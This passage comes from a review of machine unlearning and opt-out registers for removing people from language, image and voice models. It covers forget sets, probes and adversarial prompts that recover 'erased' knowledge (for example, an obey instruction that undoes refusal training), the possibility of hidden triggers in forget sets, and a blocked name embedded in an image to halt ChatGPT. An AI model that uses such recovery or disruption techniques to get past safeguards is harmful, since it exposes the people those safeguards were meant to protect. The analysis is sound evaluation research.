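| Autoencoder-guided, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.1 → 46.8 | 83.9 → 83.5 | 65.9 → 65.1 |
| Autoencoder-guided, Gemma 2 9B | 80.1 → 57.1 | 83.7 → 82.2 | 72.8 → 70.9 |
| ERUF, Llama 3.1 8B, four singers | 69.0 → 41.5 | – | – |
| CAE, Llama 3 8B | 79.6 → 15.9 | 90.7 → 72.2 | 65.7 → 65.4 |
| CAE, Llama 3.1 8B | 67.9 → 19.8 | 79.7 → 64.7 | 66.1 → 66.0 |

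These figures can't be used to rank the two methods. Llama 3.1 8B starts at 81.1 in one study and 67.9 in the other, so the researchers must have run or scored the test differently. Yamashita and colleagues also stopped training before the model lost much knowledge of related facts, while Han and colleagues accepted more damage to get more forgetting. The methods may differ only in where they fall on the same trade-off.

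The models mostly keep their general ability. Apart from MMLU, the largest losses were around four points. CAE lowered Llama 3 8B's score on a set of reasoning tasks from 42.3 to 38.7. ERUF lowered scores by 4.5 points on a test of yes-or-no questions and by 3.9 on a test of social reasoning, and changed scores on six other tests by about half a point or less.

Removing a person from a model also damages its knowledge of related people, and averages hide how uneven the damage is. Han and colleagues removed five people from one model, one after another. Removing Bruce Lee lowered the score for Jackie Chan, who had not yet been targeted, from 0.79 to 0.57. This is unsurprising, since the two have so much in common. Removing Chan then lowered the score for the next person on the list, given only as "Warren" and probably the investor Warren Buffett, from 0.76 to 0.26. This was the largest loss,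 and a developer who checked only other martial artists would have missed it. The score for the last person, Christina, hardly changed.

ERUF shows a similar pattern. Mahmood and colleagues removed five people, including Beyoncé and Muhammad Ali, and measured how often the model named five others whom they hadn't yet targeted. The average rate fell from 80% to 57%. Angelina Jolie's rate dropped from 83% to 33%, while Taylor Swift's stayed at 83%. These individual rates are rough because they seem to be based on only about six prompts per person. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that ERUF can suppress musicians who weren't targets, but they don't quantify this effect.

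### Where the forget set comes from

ERUF and CAE both need a collection of facts about the target, which researchers call a forget set. For Jackie Chan, the developer can get one from Wikidata. Han and colleagues also had ChatGPT write 70 examples for each of ten targets, and this worked about as well. But neither source would help with a private individual, who would probably have to give the developer the information they want the model to forget, such as their medical history.

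Li and colleagues describe several other risks of forget sets that users supply. Someone could intercept the material, or the company could mishandle it. A requester could include facts about other people, which would then be removed without those people's permission. The material could also contain a hidden trigger that damages the model or makes the unlearning reversible. All of this is hard for a company to check.

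Their alternative, MAGE, asks the requester only for a name, plus a short description if the name is ambiguous. It then gets the rest from the model's own memory:

1. Ask the model about the target ten times, and extract the people, works and places it mentions. Keep those that appear in at least 20% of the answers, because something mentioned only once is more likely to be noise.
2. Ask about each of these in connection with the target, and keep what recurs. The result is a network of things that the model associates with the person.
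3. Follow random paths through the network, favouring strong links, and have the model turn each link into a question whose answer is the target. One example asks which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014.
4. Build a second set of questions from paths that avoid the target, with answers such as Ed Sheeran, to mark what the model should keep.

MAGE produces training data for use with an existing unlearning method. Li and colleagues compared this data with forget sets based on Wikipedia in tests of unlearning eight celebrities with Llama 2 7B. With gradient ascent, MAGE's data lowered the score on the targets from 0.68 to 0.54, while RWKU's own data lowered it to 0.60. The score on related facts fell from 0.69 to 0.64 with either dataset. Negative preference optimisation (NPO), a variant of gradient ascent that makes smaller updates as an answer becomes unlikely, lowered the targets' score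 to 0.33 with MAGE's data. But it also lowered the score on related facts to 0.40 and the score on a general trivia test from 0.41 to 0.17.

Surprisingly, the outcome hardly changed when Li and colleagues varied the share of factually correct questions in the forget set from 0% to 100%. They suggest that matching what the model remembers matters more than accuracy. A less encouraging explanation is that every answer is the target's name, so even a false question trains the model not to say it. If so, the method may mostly suppress the name, as ERUF seems to do.

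The approach works least well for the people who need it most. For an invented author in TOFU, MAGE recovered the birthplace, genre, award and some of the books, but missed the author's gender and parents' jobs. Gradient ascent reached a forget quality of 0.05 with MAGE's data, compared with 0.17 with TOFU's own. MAGE's forget set would also leave out facts that a model stores but can't recall when asked, the kind that Calderon and colleagues studied. The company would still have to check that the requester is the target, because a name doesn't prove who sent the request.

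Yamashita and colleagues' method needs less information than any of these, because the only input specific to each request is the target's name. The lists of known and invented names are the same every time. However, nothing in the training distinguishes the target from other people with the same name, so the model would presumably learn to treat all of them as unfamiliar.

### Refusals, ignorance and invented biographies

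After unlearning, a user who asks about the target might get a refusal, a statement that the model doesn't know the person, or a made-up biography. These responses have very different consequences for the target, but all three can get a perfect score on the RWKU benchmark.

A refusal is the easiest response to train and the least informative about what the model still knows. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that refusal alone does not establish removal. For example, Han and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about the target, and its score on direct questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4. When the model had to fill in a blank in a sentence, its score fell only from 85.9 to 72.7. A refusal may also reveal that the person asked to be removed.

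A model asked about a private individual should usually say that it doesn't know the person, as it should for any stranger. CAE is designed to produce this answer. Han and colleagues asked edited models what nickname Jackie Chan acquired as a construction worker in Australia, where the correct answer is "Jackie". The model edited with CAE replied that it couldn't find any information, while the models edited with other methods answered "The Gasman", "The Smiling Assassin" and "The Bodyguard". Han and colleagues chose these examples and don't report how often each kind of answer occurred.

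Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what the model should output instead of the truth. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 80% to a person's real home town, 15% to other towns in total, and 5% to "I don't know". If training removes the real town and the rest keep their proportions, the other towns now have 75% and "I don't know" has 25%. The model no longer gives the real town, but it will usually name a wrong one. MAGE has the same problem when a developer uses its data with either method.

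The remaining two methods are harder to judge. ERUF trains the model to imitate its own steered responses. Mahmood and colleagues don't report examples of these responses, which could be of any kind. A made-up life story that never used the target's name could pass their main test. Yamashita and colleagues aim for the internal state that goes with an unknown name and report that their model's text stays fluent, but a fluent answer can be false. Even if unlearning made the target look exactly like a stranger to the model, it might still make things up about them, since Che and Li found that Gemma 2 usually answers questions about unknown entities instead of declining.

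Removing facts about a person from a model can do more harm than the loss of privacy it was meant to prevent. A model that no longer has someone's true home town, for example, may fill the gap with an invented crime, which creates a new false accusation. Partial unlearning may be especially risky because the facts that survive make the invented ones more believable, as the correct details did in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's case.

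The usual scoring can even reward the wrong answer. A test that looks for the correct nickname, "Jackie", would count CAE's reply as a leak because it mentioned "a person named Jackie", but would count "The Gasman" and "The Smiling Assassin" as successful forgetting. Of the 15 benchmarks and ways of building forget sets that Xu and colleagues list, only WPU, which is based on Wikipedia biographies, has fabrication as a stated focus.

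## Whether avoiding a person requires keeping a representation of them

TruS and TGU both let a model copy everyone's voice except a few people's. TruS keeps a pool of embeddings of the speakers it protects, and TGU retrains the model until its weights encode the difference between the target's recordings and other people's. With either method, a company that is asked to forget someone's voice needs a system that can recognise it, which may surprise the person who asked. Whether there is a way around this depends on what the system has to avoid.

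### The argument from different treatment

A model trained without any data about a person still sometimes generates faces that look like theirs. The rate depends on how strict the comparison is. Tok (2026), in *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, compared 23,856 pairs of photos of different people and chose a face-matching threshold that 1% of the pairs passed. If generated faces are like real ones in this respect, a model that generates a million invented faces will match the average person about 10,000 times at that threshold. Leaving a person out of the training data can only reduce matches to this chance rate. To go below it, the system has to change or reject pictures because they look like the person, which requires something to compare the pictures with.

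A system that copies from a sample can't avoid a person just by lacking information about them, because the sample supplies the likeness. Suppose a voice-cloning service copies every recording except those of one woman. Anyone could check whether a recording is hers by submitting it and listening to whether the clone sounds like it. The service must therefore contain the information needed to recognize her voice, which could be in the model's weights, a stored vector, a list or a separate filter.

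A counting argument gives the minimum information a service must store to avoid one person. Suppose the operator can set the service to avoid any one of N people while treating everyone else normally. Each choice produces different behaviour, so the service needs at least N different settings, and recording which one applies takes log₂ N bits. For 8 billion people that is about 33 bits, or slightly more than four characters of plain text. In practice the service needs far more, because 33 bits can only point to an entry in a list of everyone alive, and the service must also be able to recognise that person in new recordings.

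This argument rests on reasoning rather than experiment. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that a system that uses a filter to keep Spider-Man out of its pictures probably has to have learned what he looks like, even if the developer has removed every picture of him from the image model's training data.

The information can also be a gap in what the model can draw. A developer might retrain an image model without any pictures of one famous actor. If the new model can draw every other famous actor by name, someone could find the missing one by trying each name on a list. This would reveal who he is but nothing about his face, which is probably as private as a record of him can be. The gap keeps people from generating his likeness by typing his name, but not by uploading his photo.

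### Treating everyone alike

A service can avoid a person without keeping any record of them if it applies the same rule to everybody. It could refuse all reference photos, for example, or offer only invented voices. NullFace works this way, since it changes any face the user gives it and stores nothing about anyone.

Such a rule is imprecise. It would stop a patient who is about to lose her voice from cloning it, and a cartoonist from drawing the prime minister. This may be acceptable for some services, particularly if they have no good way to check whether a user has permission to copy someone.

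The rule also has to cover what goes into the system, because no rule about what comes out can guarantee that a picture resembles no real person. Even if only one person in a million passed as a match for an invented face, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people would match it. A company can still promise that it didn't use anyone's photo to make the picture.

A service can refuse every text prompt that contains a personal name without keeping any records, but this also blocks fictional characters such as Sherlock Holmes. To allow them, the service must distinguish real people's names from fictional ones, which for celebrities means keeping a record of each person. It probably has no record of a private individual, so it can't distinguish their name from one a novelist made up.

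### Recognising someone without being able to produce them

A more serious objection is that a record may be enough to recognise someone but not to reproduce them. The 33 bits in the counting argument contain nothing about anybody's face. A service that blocks names could store a hash of each blocked name, which is a code that is easy to compute from the name but hard to reverse, and compare the hash of each new name with the stored ones.

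Faces and voices are harder to protect this way. Two photos of the same person never give exactly the same numbers, and ordinary hashing turns slightly different inputs into unrelated hashes. The service has to store something that stays similar when the photo changes, which usually means an identity embedding. But Arc2Face, the generator that Tok studied, can draw realistic pictures of a person from just the 512 numbers in such an embedding. If an opt-out register of these embeddings leaked, anyone with Arc2Face could generate pictures of the people on it.

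A recogniser that outputs only yes or no can still reveal a likeness of the person. Someone could produce invented faces with an ordinary generator and keep those the recogniser accepts. If it accepts one stranger in a million, finding such a face takes about a million attempts, and the face resembles the person only as closely as the recogniser can distinguish. A service can limit each user's attempts, so this is a smaller risk than a leaked embedding.

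The objection is therefore right in principle, but much weaker for the embeddings that today's face-matching systems store, because developers trained those embeddings to capture what makes a face recognisable.

### One person in 8,192 numbers

Tok's main experiment shows how compact the information can be. Tok left Arc2Face's weights unchanged and trained a small add-on for each target, which alters the identity embedding x before the generator receives it:

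A(x) = (x + U(Dx)) / |x + U(Dx)|

The matrix D reduces the 512 numbers in x to eight, and U turns those eight into a shift. The add-on applies the shift and rescales the result to length 1. Together, D and U contain 8,192 numbers. Training moves the target's embedding to that of a substitute, while keeping other people's embeddings close to where they were. The add-on has no separate check for the target, so D and U have to capture what sets the target apart. If someone deletes D and U, the generator draws the target again.

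Tok chose 30 people from a celebrity dataset who had unusually close lookalikes, then picked each substitute from the person's three nearest lookalikes. When the substitute was the nearest lookalike, a face recognition model still identified the target in 52% of the pictures on average, and only 9 of the 30 targets disappeared completely. When it was the least similar of the three, all 30 disappeared completely. The recognition rate for retained people was about 89% in both cases, and a second recognition model gave nearly the same results.

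The nearest lookalikes had an average similarity of 0.87 to their targets, high enough that some may be the same person under two labels in the dataset. In those cases, swapping one for the other could not have hidden the target. The broader result is still plausible, because the rate of identification also fell steadily across the less similar substitutes.

The successful version makes the target easy to detect. The recognition model found a face in 710 of the 720 pictures that Arc2Face made from the targets' photos, and all 710 matched the chosen substitute. Anyone who knows what the substitute looks like could therefore submit a new photo and learn whether it shows the target, as in the voice-cloning example.

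Hernandez Cancino Estrada and colleagues put the information in Arc2Face's weights instead, where a user can't simply delete it. Each training step uses 32 embeddings of the person to be removed. The developer could destroy the embeddings afterwards, but the new weights would still change the model's output for that person. Tok tried to reproduce this method and couldn't find a setting that both hid the target and preserved other people. No official code was available at the time, so the reproduction may be at fault.

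### Four ways to look for what remains

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, describe two ways in which an edit can stop a model from drawing a concept. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit changes what the model draws when a prompt names the concept, but the model can still draw the concept if something else leads it there. In destruction-based removal, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept, whatever the input. A prompt naming the concept still guides the model towards it, but the model draws something close to it instead.

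They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including UCE, RECE and two versions of ESD. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u retrains the image network more broadly. The other three methods were:

- gradient ascent, applied here to pictures of the concept instead of text
- task vectors, which fine-tune a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then change the original model's weights in the opposite direction
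- STEREO, which searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model to resist them.

They then used four kinds of probe to look for the concept:

- Input search looks for an unusual input that makes the concept reappear. One version learns a new embedding, and another looks for an adversarial prompt.
- Visual context gives the edited model part of a picture. The model either fills in a missing area or finishes a picture that the original model has started.
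- Extra noise makes the generation process wander more widely. The probe makes 24 pictures for each prompt and keeps the one that CLIP rates closest to the concept.
- Tracing follows what the model draws in place of the concept as the edit gets stronger.

The table shows how often a classifier found the erased concept. The last column shows how often it recognised other concepts that the model should still be able to draw. Before any erasure, it recognised 78% of the model's pictures of the concepts.

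| Method | Plain prompt (%) | Learned embedding (%) | Adversarial prompt (%) | Picture started by original model (%) | Extra noise (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
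| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

A learned embedding brought the concept back in 71.2% of UCE's pictures, almost as often as the original model drew it, although all seven methods look successful with plain prompts. Gradient ascent kept the figure to 0.6% on that probe and to at most 6.5% on any probe in the table, but the classifier recognised only 52.2% of its pictures of unrelated concepts, compared with 75.0% for UCE. The three methods that best resisted the learned embedding also did the most damage to pictures of unrelated concepts.

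The probes often disagree about the same model, so a developer's conclusion could depend on which one they ran. STEREO never showed the concept with a plain prompt and rarely did under input search, the kind of attack its training anticipates. But the concept appeared 21.2% of the time when STEREO finished a picture after the original model had completed 10 of the 50 steps. RECE showed the concept 7.2% of the time with adversarial prompts and 58.2% with learned embeddings. Lu and colleagues also show individual cases in which extra noise brought back a church after both kinds of input search had failed.

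Filling in a missing area was less informative. The missing square covered only about a fifth of the picture, and the classifier was shown the whole picture. It recognised the concept between 62% and 69% of the time for every method, so it was probably responding mostly to the part the model hadn't drawn.

Tracing showed that as the edit got stronger, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to settle on one consistent replacement for the concept, while both versions of ESD produced varied pictures. Lu and colleagues interpret a consistent replacement as a sign of removal, but acknowledge that avoidance can produce one too. Tok's add-on, for example, replaces the target with the same substitute every time but leaves the generator's knowledge intact.

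None of these tests involved people. Lu and colleagues used ten kinds of object, such as golf balls and garbage trucks, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Thoroughly removing a person would probably do more damage. A golf ball has little in common with a church, but Upman and colleagues found that faces share so much that removing one can easily distort others.

### Similar tests on famous faces

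*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover Taylor Swift, Elon Musk or Adam Lambert from models in which ESD or STEREO had erased that person, making 50 attempts for each. Against ESD, two text-based searches that could use the model's weights succeeded in 90–100% of attempts. Against STEREO, those two searches and three others failed every time.

Their own probe starts with a picture of the person and checks whether the edited model can redraw it from some pattern of noise with an empty prompt. Against STEREO, this worked in 94% of attempts for Taylor Swift, 64% for Adam Lambert and 46% for Elon Musk. They conclude that STEREO cut the link between the name and the face but left the model's knowledge of the face in place.

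This conclusion needs care because a probe can produce a likeness that the network does not contain. As a control, Xiang and colleagues also ran their probe on an untrained network with random weights. An earlier version of the probe still "recovered" Taylor Swift in 88% of attempts, and a standard method did so in 86%. The likeness must have come from the picture the probe started with. The new version penalises implausible patterns of noise, and its success rate on the random network was zero.

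The random-network control rules out one kind of false positive, but a random network can't draw faces at all. Stable Diffusion can, and a good face generator can often redraw a photo of a stranger, as EG3D does. A stricter control would use pictures of someone the model had never seen. If the probe could redraw that person just as often, the 94% would measure the model's general skill with faces rather than its knowledge of Taylor Swift.

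Learned embeddings have the same weakness. Lu and colleagues used textual inversion, which is normally used to teach an image model a new subject from a few pictures, so some of UCE's 71.2% may be new learning. The comparison between methods is still useful because every method was tested with the same probe, but the absolute figures may overstate how much each model had kept.

Xie, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *PROBE*, applied a learned-embedding probe to video models. They used two sizes of CogVideoX, with 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, after a method based on LoRA had unlearned Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The probe learned from 30 videos of each man that the original model had made. The table shows the similarity between the faces in the new videos and the real person:

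| Model and person | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, Obama | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 2B, Trump | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 5B, Obama | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 5B, Trump | 0.62 | 0.12 | −0.01 |

The probe recovered very little. Similarity rose by at most about 0.03, and for Trump in the larger model it fell. But the probe often brought back objects that a negative prompt had suppressed, which is unsurprising because a negative prompt doesn't change the weights. The classifier's average score for those objects rose from 25% to 35%, compared with 56% in the original model.

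Xie and colleagues argue that anything the probe recovers must come from the model, because they kept all its weights fixed. But the embedding is learned from videos of the target, so it can also carry some information about him. They also say that a failed probe doesn't prove removal. The 5B model may no longer represent the person, or may represent him in a way this probe doesn't detect. The 2B result is easier to interpret, because similarities of 0.26 and 0.27 are well above what two strangers would normally score. Unlearning had therefore left some likeness in the videos even before the probe.

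### Refusals and what lies behind them

Checking whether knowledge remains is simpler in language models, because a tester can ask for it in different ways. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, 2025) applied unlearning to Llama 3 8B for 10, 20 or 30 public figures from RWKU, then tested it on the same ten people each time. They measured how much of the correct answer appeared in each response. Before unlearning, the model scored 0.794.

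Training the model to refuse questions about 30 people lowered its test score to 0.456. Adding an instruction to obey the user raised the score to 0.805, and adding a few related questions and answers to the prompt instead raised it to 0.804. The model had kept essentially all the knowledge the test measured and had only learned when to withhold it.

Gradient ascent lowered the score further, to 0.274. Those two prompt changes lowered it even more, probably because the training had damaged the model's ability to answer anything. A probe that altered the model's activations instead of the prompt raised the score to 0.538, so the low score with ordinary questions came partly from damage and partly from avoidance.

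Some of the other results are hard to interpret. After training with NPO, Llama scored 0.869, higher than before unlearning. Every version of a second model, Phi-3, also scored above its original 0.629. Chen and colleagues describe Phi-3 as more resistant to their probes, but the unlearning seems not to have worked, which left the probes little to recover. Their score also favors long answers, because it ignores everything in an answer except the correct words.

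The same probes recovered much less about TOFU's invented authors. A model trained to say it didn't know about ten of them scored 0.212, down from 0.732, and no probe raised the score above 0.317. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the developer has the exact material that taught the model about these authors. Nobody has a complete collection of a model's training material about a real public figure.

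They also found that methods that replace the truth with a plausible false answer were generally harder to undo than refusals. The training that best withstands a probe may therefore make the model say false things about the target person.

Even a model's confident denial can depend on how the question is worded. Chen and colleagues tested a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. When they asked who was headmaster of Hogwarts, the model denied that there was such a character, but it identified Albus Dumbledore as the headmaster when they asked who he was.

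### Deleting data and suppressing output

The probes test what a model can still produce, not whose data shaped it. Removal in Bogen and colleagues' narrower sense concerns the data, and the most certain way to achieve it is to retrain the model without that data. Gradient ascent is the clearest case of destruction in Lu and colleagues' tests, but it isn't removal in this sense, because it starts from a model that has already learned from the data and doesn't guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

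Neither removal in this sense nor suppression of outputs guarantees the other. If a developer deletes someone's phone number from the training data and retrains the model, the model could still generate that number by chance, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like. For voices, the chance is much higher if a user supplies a sample, as with the retrained VoiceBox.

A filter may stop a chatbot from showing a person's phone number while the number remains in the model's weights, where it could still affect other answers or be recovered by probing. Even a filter that never fails doesn't satisfy a law that requires the company to delete the data.

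Whether a person needs her data removed or the model's outputs suppressed depends on her complaint. Someone who objects that a company trained on her photos without permission may want them removed from the training data, and Bogen and colleagues note that suppressing outputs might not address that complaint. Someone who fears deepfakes cares about the outputs instead. European law has sometimes accepted suppression. In a 2019 case, the EU's highest court required Google to keep certain links out of its search results in EU countries, but didn't necessarily require it to delete the underlying data.

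A person might reasonably want a company both to suppress information about them and not to keep it, but these aims can conflict. Bogen and colleagues point out that the company may have to keep the information in order to recognise it in prompts or outputs. The problem is older than generative AI. Facebook once asked people to upload intimate images of themselves to another of its tools so that it could find and remove copies posted on its platform without their consent.

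## Name filters and opt-out registers in deployed services

A company that runs a generative model on its own servers can exclude specific people from the model's outputs without editing the model or steering its activations. It can keep an opt-out register, a list of people the service must not generate, and use ordinary software to check requests and outputs against it. OpenAI used a crude version of this in ChatGPT and blocked at least one name by mistake. Meta relied on adults with public Instagram accounts to opt out of an image generator themselves, but abandoned this approach after three days.

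### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name David Mayer. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), it began to answer the question "Who is David Mayer?", then deleted what it had written and showed an error message. Users soon found that the names Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza had the same effect.

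Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributed the errors to a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that checks the model's text before the user sees it. The names caused no errors in OpenAI's API, which developers use to access its models, so the models could still write them. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also ended the chat. The name appears only in the correct answer to that prompt, which suggests that the software was checking the output.

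*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?* (The New York Times, 2024) reports that an OpenAI spokesman said the company did not comment on individual cases, and that ChatGPT might sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. OpenAI also said that one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake. It fixed that name within days but did not explain the others.

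Journalists inferred the rest from what they knew about each man. The evidence is strongest for Hood, an Australian mayor who threatened to sue in 2023 because ChatGPT had falsely said he went to prison for bribery. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI settled the matter that April by agreeing to filter out the false statements, and its reporters found his name blocked a few months later. ChatGPT had also invented a sexual harassment scandal about Turley, a law professor, but he told 404 Media that he had never sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data. Techdirt guesses in *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* that OpenAI blocked his name in response.

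Zittrain, another law professor, said he had not asked for a block, and nobody found a clear reason for blocking Faber, a television news anchor. The block did not cover everyone who had sued OpenAI. The radio host Mark Walters sued the company for defamation, and ChatGPT could still output his name.

The filter on Hood's name blocked the true story about him as well as the false one. He had worked at a banknote company owned by Australia's central bank, and his lawyers told reporters that he had alerted the authorities to the bribes (Fortune, 2023). A user who asked ChatGPT who had exposed the scandal could now get an error instead of his name. Turley complained that he had been falsely accused and then "effectively erased".

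The filter also affected everyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. Another David Mayer, a theatre historian in Manchester, had already had problems for years because a Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had used the name as an alias. The historian's family said this had disrupted his travel, frozen his payments and blocked his letters. He died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not say whether his case had anything to do with the error.

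If a name always stops a chatbot, people can use it to disrupt the chatbot on purpose. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside put "David Mayer" in faint type inside a picture of a maths problem, and ChatGPT stopped when it read the picture. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

### Meta's Instagram feature

On 7 July 2026, Meta released an image generator called Muse Image inside its chatbot, Meta AI. One feature let users put any adult with a public Instagram account in a picture by mentioning the account. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that the feature was on by default and that Meta did not notify people when someone generated an image of them. Anyone who objected had to find the setting and turn it off.

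Meta told critics that the tool had protections against violent, sexual and defamatory images of real people. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members to opt out, while the talent agency CAA said that Meta should have asked for consent first. Meta withdrew the feature on 10 July. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), it said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content but that the feature had "missed the mark".

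Meta's opt-out had a much better technical design than ChatGPT's filter. Many people are called David Mayer, but each Instagram handle belongs to one account, so a setting on that account can't block a namesake. Meta also didn't need to store a face embedding to honour the opt-out.

The setting controlled only one route to a person's likeness, though. Muse Image also accepts photos that users supply, and still did after Meta withdrew the feature. Someone could presumably save a picture from Instagram and upload it, regardless of the owner's setting. Turning off the setting also would not affect pictures of a person on the public accounts of friends and relatives.

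Opting out did not remove images that users had already made, according to OECD's *Meta's AI Uses Instagram Photos Without Explicit Consent, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an AI-written entry in an incident database. Because Meta sent no notices, the people in those images might never learn that the images existed.

### Asking before or after

OpenAI's older DALL·E image models used technical measures meant to block every picture of a public figure. When the company added image generation to GPT-4o in March 2025, it allowed images of adult public figures by default and let those people opt out. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives education, history, satire and political speech as reasons for the change. Joanne Jang, who oversaw model behaviour at OpenAI, said it didn't want to decide who was "important enough" for protection. In a statement quoted by BGR, she said the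 opt-out list was open to anyone the company's models could depict.

That condition leaves out most private individuals if "depict" means drawing someone from their name, even though a user can still upload their photo.

OpenAI restricted Sora, its video app, more tightly after users made fake videos of dead celebrities and of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop. In October 2025 it paused depictions of King at his estate's request. OpenAI acknowledged strong free speech interests but said public figures and their families should ultimately control how their likeness is used, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After 'Disrespectful' Videos* (2025). It then announced stronger guardrails against copying the voice or likeness of people who had not opted in, according to Biometric Update. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful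 content* describes controls that let people decide who could use their likeness, revoke that permission, and delete videos they appeared in.

| Service | Default for a person's likeness | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E | Blocked for public figures | Nobody |
| GPT-4o images, March 2025 | Allowed for adult public figures, within content rules | The person depicted, to opt out |
| Sora, from October 2025 | Restricted unless the person opted in | The person depicted, to opt in |
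| Muse Image mentions, July 2026 | Allowed for adults with public Instagram accounts | The person depicted, to opt out |

It isn't clear whether OpenAI still runs the 2025 opt-out list. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) nor the more recent *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* mentions it, though both describe checks on prompts, uploaded images and generated images. Opting out of one company's service also doesn't cover its competitors' services. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, xAI's Grok 3 placed almost no restrictions on images when OpenAI introduced its list.

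### Where a service can check a register

The simplest check compares the names in a prompt with the names on the register. The software can convert both to lower case and remove accents before comparing their hashes. This check misses spellings that aren't on the register and flags everyone who shares a listed name. A language model could use the rest of the prompt to judge which David Mayer the user means, but the register would then need a description of the right one, such as "theatre historian, Manchester". The description would make the check more accurate, and a leaked register would reveal more about the people on it.

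A name check can't protect someone whose photo or recording a user uploads. For that, the service computes an identity embedding e of each uploaded face or voice and compares it with the embeddings r₁, r₂, … of everyone on the register. It blocks the request if the closest match exceeds a threshold τ:

max cos(e, rᵢ) > τ

This works even if the generative model has never learned the person. TruS, the voice-cloning method that changes activations only for opted-out speakers, needs this kind of check first.

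The service can make the same comparison on the finished output. This catches users who got around the name check with a description or a misspelling. It also flags invented faces that happen to resemble someone on the register, and by then the service has already used the compute to generate the picture. For speech, the service has to generate some audio before it can compare voices, so in a live conversation it would either start speaking late or play a few words unchecked.

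In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.0, checking both the prompt and the image caught more violations than either check alone. The company used prompts designed to produce images that break its rules, and only some of these prompts concerned real people. In the ordinary mode, a grader found 685 rule-breaking images. The prompt check flagged 77.2% of them, the image check flagged 87.3%, and at least one of the two flagged 96.1%. If the checks had made their mistakes independently, they would together have missed 2.9% (0.228 × 0.127) instead of 3.9%, so some requests are evidently hard for both.

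The system did worse in a mode that reasons before drawing, where the two checks together missed 12.5% of rule-breaking images. Only 6.7% of images made in that mode broke the rules, compared with 22.0% otherwise, so those that did may have been harder to detect.

Extra checks also block legitimate requests. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o's image generation with prompts from outside testers, letting the chatbot refuse requests before generation raised the share of safe results from 95.5% to 97.1%, but it also raised the share of permitted requests that were refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, that share rose only from 0.4% to 0.7%.

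### How false matches add up

As with TruS, the risk of a false match grows with the number of people on the register. If the matcher confuses two different people with probability p, and the register contains N people, the chance that an unrelated face matches at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This assumes that the errors are independent. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the register holds 10,000 people, P is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, so the service wrongly flags about 9.5% of unrelated faces.

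| People on the register | Chance of wrongly flagging one unrelated face | Chance of wrongly flagging a photo of five unrelated people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 99% |

Suppose a service checks uploaded photos against an opt-out register of 10,000 people. Each day, users upload a million photos of one unregistered person each, plus 1,000 photos of people on the register. If the matcher catches 950 of those 1,000 but also flags about 95,000 of the others, only about 1% of its flags are correct. Staff can't review that many photos, and refusing them all would annoy many users who only wanted a harmless edit, such as a new haircut. The service could ask flagged users to prove who they are, but it would then be collecting identity documents from tens of thousands of people a day to protect the privacy of 10,000.

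The errors would also be unevenly distributed. Most people would rarely resemble anyone on the register closely enough to match, but a registered person's twin might match every time. The twin would be in much the same position as the other people named David Mayer, though a face is harder to change than the spelling of a name.

A service can avoid most of this by making fewer comparisons. If the user names the person in the photo, the software can compare the face with that person's entry alone, and the risk returns to 1 in 100,000. But a user who wants to evade the register will leave out the name or give a false one. The task is easier for an opt-in system, which can compare an uploaded face with the one face the account holder has enrolled and refuse anything else. It still has to store faces, but only those of people who want the service to depict them.

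### Erasure and the records it requires

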